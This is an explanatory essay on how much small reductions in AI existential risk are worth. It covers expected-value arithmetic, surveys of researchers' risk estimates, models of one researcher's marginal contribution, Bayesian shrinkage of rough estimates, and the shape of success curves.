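# Small reductions in the risk of catastrophe: what they are worth, and how people keep working when they expect to fail

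## What does it mean to lower a risk by a small amount?

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills every human being or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Researchers, engineers and campaigners work to prevent such events. Many of them now worry most about artificial intelligence (AI), because they fear that people will build systems more capable than humans and lose control of them. Some of the people doing this work believe that it will probably fail. This raises the question, in ethics and decision theory, of whether a slight reduction in risk can justify the effort, and the question, in psychology, of how expecting to fail affects a person's motivation.

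Suppose a researcher thinks an AI catastrophe is 90% likely. She has perhaps thirty working years left, and she guesses that, if they go well, her work will lower that figure to 89.9%. She could instead teach, treat patients, or see more of her children. Whether the research is worth doing depends partly on what she values, partly on facts about her work, and partly on what a change from 90% to 89.9% amounts to. Intuition is a poor guide to the last of these, because the same change can look negligible or large depending on how one writes it down.

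### Degrees of belief and expected value

A probability of this kind is a degree of belief. An AI catastrophe would happen once or not at all, so nobody can estimate its probability from the frequency of past cases, the way an insurer does with house fires. When the researcher says 90%, she means she is about as confident as she would be of drawing a black ball from an urn with 90 black balls and 10 white ones. Pessimism in this sense is a belief about the odds, which even a cheerful person can hold.

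It helps to imagine a thousand worlds that look, as far as she can tell, exactly like her own. At 90%, catastrophe strikes 900 of them and 100 survive. Add her work, and the numbers are 899 and 101. Her 0.1 percentage points are therefore a one-in-a-thousand chance that her career decides the outcome. (Strictly this is a net figure. Safety work can backfire, and a career that would rescue two worlds in a thousand and ruin one comes to the same 0.1 points.)

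The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 10% chance of paying £100 has an expected value of £10, though no such ticket ever pays £10. For the researcher, write s for the probability of survival, V for the value of the future if humanity survives, and D for the value of what happens if it does not. The expected value of the future is then

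sV + (1 − s)D.

If her work raises s by a small amount d, the new expected value is (s + d)V + (1 − s − d)D, and subtracting the old one leaves

d(V − D).

The formula no longer contains the starting probability s, so a given cut in risk is worth the same to a pessimist and an optimist, as long as V and D do not depend on how dangerous the world is.

A fall in risk from 90% to 89.9% can be meaningful even though nobody's confidence is precise to a tenth of a percentage point, because a person can know the size of a change better than she knows the total. A driver who could not say within half a tonne what his lorry weighs still knows roughly how much a passenger adds. Similarly, the researcher can ask in which situations her work would matter and how likely those are, without first settling whether the risk is 85% or 95%. Her estimate may also be very shaky, but that is a separate problem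 from not knowing the overall risk.

She needs to estimate her marginal contribution, meaning what one more person adds. Suppose a thousand people together lower the risk from 90% to 80%, an average of 0.01 percentage points each. The next recruit could add less than that, because her predecessors may have already taken the most useful problems, or more, because they may lack exactly the skill she brings.

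### The same cut from three starting points

An absolute risk reduction is the fall in a probability, measured in percentage points. A relative risk reduction is that fall as a share of the starting risk. The same change can also be measured as the proportional increase in the chance of survival, or as a change in the odds of survival, which are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe. The researcher's odds are 1 to 9. The log odds are the logarithm of the odds, and in base two, doubling the odds adds one bit.

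The table shows an absolute cut of 0.1 percentage points in each of these units, from three starting risks. The last column multiplies 0.001 by a world population of about 8 billion.

| Risk before and after | Relative fall in risk | Relative rise in chance of survival | Gain in log odds of survival | Expected present lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 0.9% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.153 bits | 8 million |
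| 90% → 89.9% | 0.11% | 1% | 0.016 bits | 8 million |
| 99.9% → 99.8% | 0.10% | 100% | 1.001 bits | 8 million |

If the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone starts at 1%, lowering it by 0.1 percentage points removes a tenth of the danger. If it starts at 90%, the same reduction removes about a nine-hundredth, which hardly sounds worth a career. If it starts at 99.9%, the reduction removes an even smaller share of the danger but doubles humanity's chance of survival, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The expected number of lives saved is the same in all three cases, about eight million, which is roughly the population of New York City.

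For small changes, the gain in log odds is approximately d divided by s(1 − s), in natural logarithms, so it is smallest when survival and catastrophe are equally likely and grows towards either extreme. At a starting risk of 50%, the same cut would add only 0.006 bits. Log odds are a natural unit for evidence, because independent pieces of evidence add up in them, and some writers on AI risk think of effort as adding up in the same way. They are a bad unit for the worth of a result, because they don't measure how much better off anyone is.

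This is why "doubling our chances" is informative only if we also know the starting chance. Doubling a 40% chance of survival adds 40 percentage points, or 3.2 billion expected lives. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance adds one part in a million, which people in the field call a microdoom, or 8,000 expected lives. That is still a remarkable thing for one person to do, but it is 400,000 times less than the first doubling. "Only a tenth of a point" misleads in the opposite direction, because it invites comparison with the 89.9 points of risk that remain. The researcher's choice affects only that tenth of a point, which is the difference between losing 900 worlds out of 1,000 and losing 899.

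The figure of 8 million is an average over a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving everybody and a 999-in-a-thousand chance of changing nothing, and a person may reasonably feel that this is not the same as rescuing 8 million people for certain. It also includes only people alive now and assumes that the catastrophe would kill all of them. A permanent loss of control over the future would be an existential catastrophe even if most people stayed alive, and it would need a different calculation.

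### How many people think the problem probably lost?

People's estimates differ as widely as the rows of the table. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of "doom" from below 0.01%, for the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, above 95%. The figures are second-hand, and according to the paper, "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly. The list shows the range of views but gives little indication of how many people hold each one.

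AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. Its general question asks, without specifying a date, for the probability of advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The newest answers date from December 2024 and were published in September 2026. The median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

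In the 2023 round, which AI Impacts described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median answer to the same general question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%, so about one researcher in twenty answered 70% or higher. In the later round, 26% gave at least a 25% chance, so at most 26% could have answered above 50%. Only a minority of AI researchers, then, think catastrophe is more likely than not, while a one-in-ten chance is a fairly ordinary estimate.

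These numbers have known weaknesses. About 10% of those invited in 2024 replied, and as Portfolio notes, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they publish less in the places from which AI Impacts drew its sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the framing of the 2023 question. Wording does matter somewhat. In the peer-reviewed version of that survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how they were asked, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. That difference is too small to turn the median researcher into a pessimist or to remove the concern.

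More recent surveys ask different things, so their results do not line up neatly:

- In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For the period to 2100, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports, the median expert gave 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Most of humanity could survive such an event. On the other hand, a bloodless loss of control would not count.
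- In October 2026 Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.
- In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, that others thought the risk low and the evidence very weak, and that some thought too little was known for any estimate.

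Pessimism is much more common among people who seek out the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event began, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts one. Among the general public, 53% of 1,770 American adults said in an October 2025 YouGov poll that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The poll result is hard to interpret, because "somewhat likely" could mean 20% to one person and 60% to another.

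Several current and former employees of AI companies gave their own estimates in 2026. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no date given, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, whose reported estimate is 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

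That condition matters because someone can accept the 70% without being a pessimist in the sense defined above. If she thinks a slowdown is as likely as not, and puts the risk with a slowdown at 10%, her overall figure is 40%. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a pessimist in that sense. He told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he thinks the death of everyone on the planet is "the most likely outcome".

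Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to such numbers in the same report, arguing that a scientific claim has to be open to proof or disproof. She is right that no single outcome could refute an estimate of 10%, or of 90%. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks 10% within a decade is not unreasonable, concedes in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". But someone choosing a career acts on some view of the odds, whether or not she writes it down, and her decision depends less on the level of risk than on how much she can change it. Khlaaf's objection is stronger when applied to that change, because the size of a reduction is at least as hard to check as the size of the risk.

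### The argument for working anyway

The basic case for the researcher's career goes like this:

1. The survival of humanity is worth vastly more than an existential catastrophe.
2. Her work raises the probability of survival by a known amount, say 0.1 percentage points.
3. No other use of the same effort has a higher expected value.
4. An option is justified if no available alternative has a higher expected value.
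5. So her work is justified.

The argument does not use the 90% figure. Expecting to fail counts against the work only if it undermines one of the argument's premises, which it might do in several ways.

The most obvious objection is to premise 2, which treats the size of the reduction as known. How much one more researcher lowers the risk is an empirical question. So is whether the same effort changes the probability less when failure is already likely, as it can on a logistic success curve, the S-shaped curve that results if equal effort adds equal amounts to the log odds. The premise also assumes that the researcher will do the work. If people who expect to fail try less, the reduction will be smaller than 0.1 points, so the psychology of motivation and researchers' own accounts of how they keep going are relevant to estimating it.

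Premise 1 is less secure than it looks, because the value of escaping one danger depends on how long humanity survives afterwards. If it soon meets another, it has gained less than the word "survival" suggests. Premise 3 covers choices within the field as well as the choice to enter it. A pessimist has to decide whether to prepare for the world she expects or for the less likely one in which her preparations would help. Someone who accepts all of this can still reject premise 4, because a chance of making a difference may be too small to base a life on, whatever its expected value.

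Questions about hope raise the opposite problem for premise 4. If it can be reasonable to persist against the odds out of loyalty, for example, or because of the kind of person one wants to be, then the researcher may have reason to continue even when the expected value of the work is too low to justify it on its own.

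## How far can one more researcher lower the risk?

The researcher in the example guessed that her career would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 microdooms. She can't check this, because she can't observe what the risk would have been if she had chosen another career. Other people facing the same choice have guessed how much the whole field of AI safety lowers the risk, then worked out one person's contribution. Their answers range from about a hundredth of a microdoom to a few hundred. The highest are averages, which are a poor guide to how much a newcomer would add.

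### Three models of the field

Three simple models from 2023 start from a field of 350 people. In the logarithmic model, a workforce of some ideal size, set at 100,000, would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and each newcomer adds less than the one before. Its result fits the formula

R(N) = 0.20 × ln(1 + N) / ln(1 + 100,000),

where R(N) is the absolute risk reduction that N people achieve together. Since ln(100,001) is about 11.5, the next person adds roughly 0.0174 divided by the size of the field. For a field of 350 that comes to 49 microdooms.

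The field has grown since then. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, cites a count of about 1,100 people in September 2025, some 600 of them in technical work. The same formula gives very different answers for fields of different sizes:

| People in the field | Total risk reduction | Average per person | Added by the next person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 10.2 points | 291 microdooms | 49 microdooms |
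| 1,100 | 12.2 points | 111 microdooms | 16 microdooms |
| 10,000 | 16.0 points | 16 microdooms | 1.7 microdooms |

The researcher's guess of 1,000 microdooms is about sixty times the model's estimate for the next recruit to a field of 1,100 people. She may be exceptional, but she would need a reason to think so.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the ideal workforce could remove 20 points of risk, and hardly at all on the size of that workforce. If the ideal size were 10 million, the 351st person would still add 35 microdooms. If the ideal workforce could remove only 2 points of risk, she would add 5. So the model mostly converts a guess about what an enormous field could do into a guess about what one person could do. It also gives odd results for the earliest researchers, with the first lowering the risk by 1.2 points and the first ten together lowering it by 4.2.

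The Pareto model allows for differences between people. It is based on the assumptions that the existing 350 people together lower the risk by 10 percentage points and that a tenth of them account for 90% of that reduction. The median person then averts 31 microdooms, someone at the 80th percentile 106, and someone at the 90th percentile 269. The mean is 286, higher than the 90th percentile figure, because a few people at the top account for most of the reduction.

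The figure of 286 microdooms is an average, 10 percentage points divided by 350 people. The logarithmic model gives almost the same average for a field of that size, 291, but the next person adds only 49. A newcomer who took 286 as her own expected contribution would overstate it about sixfold. The median person's 31 microdooms are also a share of the credit for work already done. The world could lose much less than that if she left. If newcomers' contributions vary as much as people's do in the Pareto model, but average 49 microdooms, the median newcomer adds about 5. With 1,100 people already in the field, she adds fewer than 2.

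In the linear model, growth from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by 10 points, and everyone who joins contributes equally. Ten points divided by 9,650 people is about 10 microdooms each. The logarithmic model gives a higher figure for the next person, 49 microdooms, but a smaller total reduction over the same range, 5.8 points.

On all three models, one more career averts at least a microdoom. But each model starts from the assumption that AI safety work removes 10 or 20 percentage points of risk, so it would give the same answer even if the field had achieved nothing.

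An estimate from 2022 also used the average effect of a researcher instead of the effect of adding one more. It divided the chance that researchers would avert a disaster by the expected number of researchers. A reader objected that a field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of a field of 1,000. He suggested assuming that each doubling of the total effort removes some percentage of the risk. The revised estimate includes a correction for the marginal effect.

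### Two estimates from April 2026

Hazem, a first-year university student, estimated that he would have to give about $5 million a year to charity to match the good he could do by working on AI safety. He assumed that the money would go to charities recommended by GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, and that saving a life through them costs $4,000.

He chose deliberately sceptical inputs. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.75% and assumed that each doubling of cumulative research removes 5% of the risk. He assumed he would graduate in 2029 and work for 3.6 years before artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) arrived. Because junior researchers produce less, he counted those years as 1.7 researcher-years, out of about 15,000 for the field. He then kept only 30% of the result because somebody else might have done the work anyway.

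All this came to $13.6 million for the career, or 3,400 lives at $4,000 each. He raised the figure to $18.4 million, reasoning that donations lose some of their value if AI soon ends poverty or kills the people the donations have saved. That is $5.1 million a year over 3.6 years.

The risk reduction behind these sums is tiny. Hazem's calculation counts about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born, and 3,400 lives out of 90 billion is 0.038 microdooms. The logarithmic model gives about four hundred times as much for a field of 1,100. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, his answer falls to about $450,000 a year. His estimate also seems to be another average, since his published figures fit a calculation in which the whole field removes about 15% of the risk and every researcher-year contributes equally. If each doubling removes 5% of the risk, the next researcher-year would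 remove about half as much as that average.

In May 2026 a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the 0.75% Hazem had credited to the group should have been 25%. Even the group's most optimistic individual forecast was higher than 0.75%. Hazem could not say where the number had come from, and thought he had probably failed to check it while using an AI model to find sources. Since the estimated value is proportional to the starting risk, the correction multiplies it by 33, to roughly $170 million a year, or $15 million if only people now alive count. The implied risk reduction rises to 1.3 microdooms.

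The mistake made the estimate too low, so correcting it does not support the opposite conclusion. But Hazem warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and he now stands by the article only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Using the 0.38% that he cites from a tournament of skilled forecasters instead gives $2.5 million a year. Disagreement about this one input therefore changes the answer even more than the error did.

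Another estimate from the same month measures the benefit in years of life. In its cautious version, extinction would come in 30 years and the field has a 1% chance of reducing the risk by 1%. The author divides the benefit among 10,000 researchers working for 20 years and gets about 40 years of life, or roughly one life, for each researcher's year of work. In the middle version, extinction would come in ten years and the field has 2,500 researchers and a 50% chance of reducing the risk by 5%. Each researcher's year of work then saves about a million years of life, or one life every five working minutes.

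These too are averages over everybody in the field. The more serious gap is that the author never gives a starting risk, so it is unclear what "5%" is 5% of. If it means 5 percentage points, the starting risk doesn't matter, and each researcher averts 10 microdooms in the middle version and 0.01 in the cautious one. If it means a twentieth of the existing risk, the result has to be multiplied by that risk:

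| Starting risk | Middle version, reading 5% as relative |
|---|---|
| 90% | one life every 6 minutes |
| 10% | one life every 50 minutes |
| 1% | one life every 8 hours |

For a pessimist, the two readings give nearly the same result. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, the relative reading lowers the estimate from twelve lives saved per hour to about one per working day, and lowers the cautious estimate to one life per century of work.

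### What nobody has measured

The most important unknown is how much risk a doubling of effort removes. If it removes 5% of whatever risk there is, as Hazem assumes, then one more person in a field of 1,100 removes about 67 millionths of the risk. That is 61 microdooms if the risk is 90%, about 7 if it is 10%, and less than 1 if it is 1%. The 5% comes from the reader's comment on the 2022 estimate, in which he suggested 5–10% as an example. To measure the effect of a doubling, someone would have to compare how often catastrophe happens in worlds with larger and smaller fields. Researchers can measure whether a method makes today's systems behave better, but they still have to judge how far that lowers the chance of a catastrophe with later systems.

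Replaceability is a little easier to think about. Suppose the researcher would avert 16 microdooms in a job and the runner-up would have averted 12, so that she adds 4 by taking it. If the runner-up then takes another safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty, and still averts 12, her contribution is back to 16. Her effect therefore depends on a chain of other people's choices that she never sees.

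Hazem says his 30% is a judgement call. As evidence that newcomers are not fully replaceable, he notes that applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, grow by a factor of 1.8 a year, while the number of people doing research grows by a factor of 1.25. These figures could equally suggest that newcomers are replaceable. If applicants are increasing faster than positions, a growing number of people are waiting to fill each post, and the field may be short of funding or supervisors rather than researchers. The figures would support Hazem's conclusion only if most of the applicants could not do the work.

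Researchers also differ in how much they contribute. The Pareto model attributes 90% of the impact to a tenth of them. Hazem used a study of Norwegian universities in which output was much less unequal, with about 20% of tenured staff producing half of it and the less productive half of staff producing 15%. But that study measured academic publications, which may have little to do with preventing a catastrophe. Someone who knows nothing about her own abilities can use the mean in an expected-value calculation, but she will probably do less than the mean, because most people do. After a few years she will have some evidence about where she stands, and can leave if it is discouraging.

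### When safety work does harm

Yudkowsky, commenting on Hazem's article, thought it far too generous to treat achieving nothing as a safety researcher's worst outcome, as the discussion so far has done. He wrote that "having the sign end up positive" is the hard part, meaning that it is hard to do more good than harm. In his view, even useless research does harm because it takes up other people's attention, and researchers who exaggerate their results encourage false hope.

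Michael Dickens, another commenter, believes much past safety research was harmful because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. He also suspects that experiments on current models draw people away from more important long-term problems. He would advise against starting a career in AI safety without a theory of how such work has done harm and a plan for avoiding it.

The arithmetic depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. If the work averts g microdooms when it helps and adds h when it harms, and the chance of harm is q, the expected reduction is

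(1 − q)g − qh.

If a career has a probability q of adding h microdooms and otherwise averts g, its expected benefit is zero when h is (1 − q)/q times as large as g. In a reply to Dickens, Hazem sketched a case with a 90% chance that each doubling of the field lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises it by 10%. The chance of harm reduces the expected benefit in that case by only a fifth. But if a career has an 80% chance of averting 16 microdooms and a 20% chance of adding 64, the expected gain and loss are both 12.8 microdooms, so its expected benefit is zero.

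A researcher can do four times as much harm as good in a fairly ordinary way, by bringing dangerous systems forward. If her work brings them forward by ten days, all 1,100 people in the field lose ten days of preparation. Together they lose about 30 researcher-years, which is as much as she contributes in a thirty-year career. If she brings the systems forward by 50 days, they lose five times what she contributes. This comparison is rough, because a day of another researcher's time may be worth more or less than a day of hers, but it shows why Dickens worries about research with commercial uses.

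Another commenter cited the default settings of a model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which give a small AI safety project a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 70% chance of a good effect if it has any. If good and bad effects are equally large, such a project keeps 40% of the value it would have if every effect were good. Nobody has shown that 70% is right. At 50% the expected benefit would be zero, and below that the project would do harm on average, so an error in this figure can reverse the recommendation, unlike an error in the size of the effect. The researcher may therefore learn more by asking what would make her project backfire than by refining her estimate of its benefits.

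### Why rough estimates should shrink

An estimate can be too high even when it has no known mistake. Suppose someone has three options, all in fact worth nothing, makes an unbiased estimate of each with a standard error of 1, and picks the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that her choice will on average look about 0.85 better than it is. With thirty options the average overestimate is about 2, because there are more chances for a large upward error. A person who makes rough estimates for many careers and picks the highest is in the same position, and the career she picks will often be one about which very little is known.

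The usual correction combines the estimate with a prior, a distribution that describes how good such options tend to be. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued for doing this with charities. He compares a restaurant that has 3 reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would rather eat at the second. He notes that a beer-rating website produces this kind of ranking by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average score of 3.66. The same method would give the restaurants scores of 3.97 and 4.70.

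Karnofsky thinks that people who multiply guesses together and act on the product have left out this step. To work through his version, suppose that a researcher's calculation credits her career with saving 100,000 lives, equal to 12.5 microdooms. Suppose also that, before doing it, she thought the value of such careers was normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 100 lives. If the estimate is X and the standard deviations of the prior and of the estimate's error are τ and σ, the adjusted expectation is

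Xτ² / (τ² + σ²).

The calculation is so rough that its standard error is as large as its estimate of 100,000 lives, so the adjusted value is about 0.1 lives. If she had claimed a million lives, with an error of a million, the adjusted value would be 0.01. On these assumptions, an estimate of X has an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1), with both measured in units of the prior's standard deviation. The adjusted value is largest when X is 1 and falls towards zero as X grows beyond that.

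This severe result depends on the normal prior. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 lives all but rules out a career that saves 100,000, so hardly any evidence could make her believe in one. A log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed, allows for careers that differ by factors of ten or a hundred. Suppose the median is 100 lives, one standard deviation is a factor of 10, and the error in her estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of 100. On a scale of powers of ten, the prior is centred on 2 with a variance of 1, and her estimate is 5 with an error variance of 4.

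The estimate therefore gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth, and the adjusted median is 10 to the power of 2.6, about 400 lives. Because the distribution has a long upper tail, its mean is higher, at about 3,300 lives. That is three per cent of her original estimate, but about thirty thousand times the figure from the normal prior. A larger estimate would now raise the adjusted mean a little. If she had estimated ten million lives, with the same proportional error, the adjusted mean would be 2.5 times as high.

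However, much of the 3,300 comes from the prior. The log-normal prior already has a mean of about 1,400 lives, so her estimate little more than doubles it. If one standard deviation of the prior is a factor of about 3 instead of 10, the adjusted mean is only 280 lives. The calculation also ignores harm, because a log-normal variable can't be negative. With the 70–30 odds from the previous section, and harms as large as benefits, the 3,300 falls to about 1,300.

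### Which prior?

Dickens (2016), in *On Priors*, applied different priors to the same estimates. He measured value relative to a donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. He took a rough estimate that work on existential risk was worth 10⁴⁰ times as much, with an error of two orders of magnitude, and calculated how much of that value would remain after adjusting for each prior. Some priors were log-normal, and others were Pareto distributions, which have thicker tails.

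| Prior | What is left of an estimate of 10⁴⁰ |
|---|---|
| Log-normal, spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude | 225 |
| Log-normal, spread of 1 order of magnitude | 100 million |
| Log-normal, spread of 1.5 orders of magnitude | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 9.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 3.0 × 10³⁴ |

(The log-normal figures match medians, though Dickens calls them expected values. The means would be somewhat higher, but beside differences of this size that hardly matters.)

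Dickens settled on the log-normal prior with the narrowest spread, partly because he could not believe that a dollar for AI safety did as much good as $94 quadrillion for GiveDirectly, as the Pareto prior with α = 3 implies. He rightly admits that choosing a prior for its results partly begs the question. His defence, which is reasonable, is that people have fairly good intuitions about some comparisons and can use those to set a prior for comparisons where they have none. But the cases he can check, such as cash transfers against mosquito nets, differ by a factor of about ten, and he has to extrapolate from them to a factor of 10⁴⁰.

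Carl Shulman replied that someone who uses a fixed prior can't correct its shape in response to evidence. For example, evidence that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years is also evidence that some actions have very large effects. He recommends spreading confidence over several candidate distributions and adjusting the weights as evidence comes in. Dickens agreed that putting even a 10% weight on the Pareto prior would mean discounting a high estimate much less.

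*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, the fullest answer to Karnofsky, argues that if someone has already lowered their estimate because it seemed too good to be true, lowering it again with the same prior wrongly counts that prior twice. This applies to Hazem's figures, because he deliberately chose sceptical inputs. It applies less to the microdoom models, which show no sign of such a discount.

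Its main argument is that only an extreme prior could defeat the case for work on existential risk. It quotes Shulman's observation that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving spending in rich ones. Under a normally distributed prior, only one charity in hundreds of billions should be seven standard deviations above the median. Results that extreme have already occurred, so Karnofsky's simplest model can't describe charities correctly.

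The article then treats an estimate as either right or worthless. In one calculation from a talk on AI risk, research saves eight present lives per dollar, while international aid saves one per $1,000. For aid to save more lives per dollar, the chance that this calculation is right would have to be below roughly one in ten thousand. This argument is an effective way to shift the burden of proof, but it is too simple, because the estimate could also be fifty times too high, or the research could do more harm than good.

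Karnofsky replied that a model can be useful without being realistic, and that nobody had offered a better one with different implications. He also thought that back-of-the-envelope calculations would have shown enormous value for a great many past actions, few of which worked out. The article answers that if the claim was only that a project had a 10% chance of success, a few failures tell us little about whether the claim was right. Both points seem fair. Someone could make progress by listing past claims and checking them, although people would disagree about which claims to include.

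Karnofsky's conclusions depend on how quickly large effects become rare. He expects the conclusions to hold if effects ten times as large are more than ten times as rare. The article gives an example in which they may not. Suppose that one charity in a thousand saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Effects 100 times as large are then 1,000 times as rare, which meets his condition. But if careful research can pick out the best charity in a thousand, it may also be able to make a useful guess at the best in a thousand of those, because good enough evidence can overcome a low prior.

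Most people in this argument agree that rough estimates should shrink, but disagree about how. Toby Ord, a philosopher who commented on GiveWell's article, accepted the adjustment but stressed that it corrects how people calculate expected value and is not an objection to maximising it. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky and later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to go further. He thought explicit expected values were often the wrong tool, and that using them was like trying to explain the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. Another commenter, Jonah S., objected that good and bad options can differ by several orders of magnitude, and that intuition alone often misses the difference.

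The difference has little practical effect for the researcher, because either way she has good reason to investigate before committing. A better-grounded estimate shrinks less, as *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally* also points out. In the log-normal example, if she could reduce her error from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10, and the estimate stayed at 100,000 lives, its adjusted value would rise from 3,300 to about 12,000. The estimate might well fall when she looked into it, but she would learn this before spending thirty years on the work.

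## Does effort achieve more or less when failure is likely?

A 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk is worth the same to a pessimist as to an optimist, but they may expect a year of work to reduce the risk by different amounts. One more good piece of research may not be enough if humanity is far from surviving, and may not be needed if humanity is almost sure to survive. On this view, effort achieves most when the outcome is in doubt. But other assumptions about how effort works are just as natural, and some imply that effort achieves most when failure is likely.

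### The logistic success curve

Suppose that humanity survives if the quality of its safety research, plus some luck, exceeds a threshold. Let x stand for how far the quality is above the threshold, with negative values for research that falls short. If luck follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has somewhat thicker tails, the probability of survival is

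P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When the research exactly meets the threshold, x is 0 and P is 50%. At x = −2.2 the probability is 10%, at −4.6 it is 1%, and at −6.9 it is 0.1%. Turning the formula round gives

x = ln(P / (1 − P)),

so x is the log odds of survival. An improvement of a given size in the research therefore adds a fixed amount to the log odds, however high the threshold is. What it adds to the probability depends on the slope of the curve, which is P(1 − P). The slope is 0.25 at a 50% chance of survival, 0.09 at 10%, about 0.01 at 1% and about 0.001 at 0.1%. It is equally low at the other end, with 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%.

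The researcher's guess of 1,000 microdooms assumed a 10% chance of survival. On this curve, the same career would avert about 2,800 microdooms if the chance were 50%, about 110 if it were 1%, and 11 if it were 0.1%. So if she became much more pessimistic about humanity's chances but kept her other beliefs, she would have to lower her estimate of what she could achieve.

For larger amounts of effort it is easier to count in bits. One bit would take about sixty careers like hers.

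| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points | Expected present lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 380 million |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.3 billion |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 650 million |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 | 78 million |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 8 million |

A bit raises the chance of success about 170 times as much at 50% as at 0.1%. It takes ten bits to get from 0.1% to 51%, and the first five only reach 3%. But the early bits contribute as much to the final result as the later ones. If ten people contribute a bit each, removing any one of them lowers the final chance from 51% to 34%, whether she came first or last. The value of her bit therefore depends on humanity's chance after everyone has finished. A forecast of 0.1% should already include the work that other people will do later, so a pessimist who gives that figure is saying that others probably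 won't contribute the other nine bits.

### When the curve is the wrong shape

Nobody has measured this curve, and its lower end depends heavily on the assumption about luck. With logistic luck, a small improvement in research at a 0.1% chance of survival achieves 1/250 as much as it would at 50%. With normally distributed luck, it achieves about 1/120 as much. With a Cauchy distribution, which has very thick tails, it achieves about 1/100,000 as much, because the chance falls to 0.1% only when the research is extremely far below the threshold. People who disagree only about the shape of the tail could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of almost a thousand.

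If everyone knew the exact threshold and luck played no part, the curve would become a step. Effort would achieve nothing until the total reached the threshold, and further effort would add nothing. A pessimist who knew the total would fall well short would have no reason to add to it.

A problem may also need several independent successes. Suppose survival requires five separate things to go right, each with a 50% chance. The overall chance is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. One bit of progress on one of the five raises that part to 66.7% and the whole to 4.2%, a gain of about one percentage point. If the other four parts were already certain, the same progress would add 16.7 points. Work on a single part can't raise the overall chance above 6.25% unless the others also improve. In a case like this, the value of one bit of progress depends on which part of the problem it improves.

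A commenter on Yudkowsky's post about log odds defended the unit with a similar case, a combination lock. Someone who learns the first digit of a lock with ten digits on each dial has made about 3.3 bits of progress. People can agree on that even if they disagree about the chance of success because one thinks the lock has three dials and another thinks it has ten. But each digit learned multiplies the chance that a guess will open the lock by ten, including the last, which raises it from 10% to 100%, so the returns never diminish and the curve isn't S-shaped.

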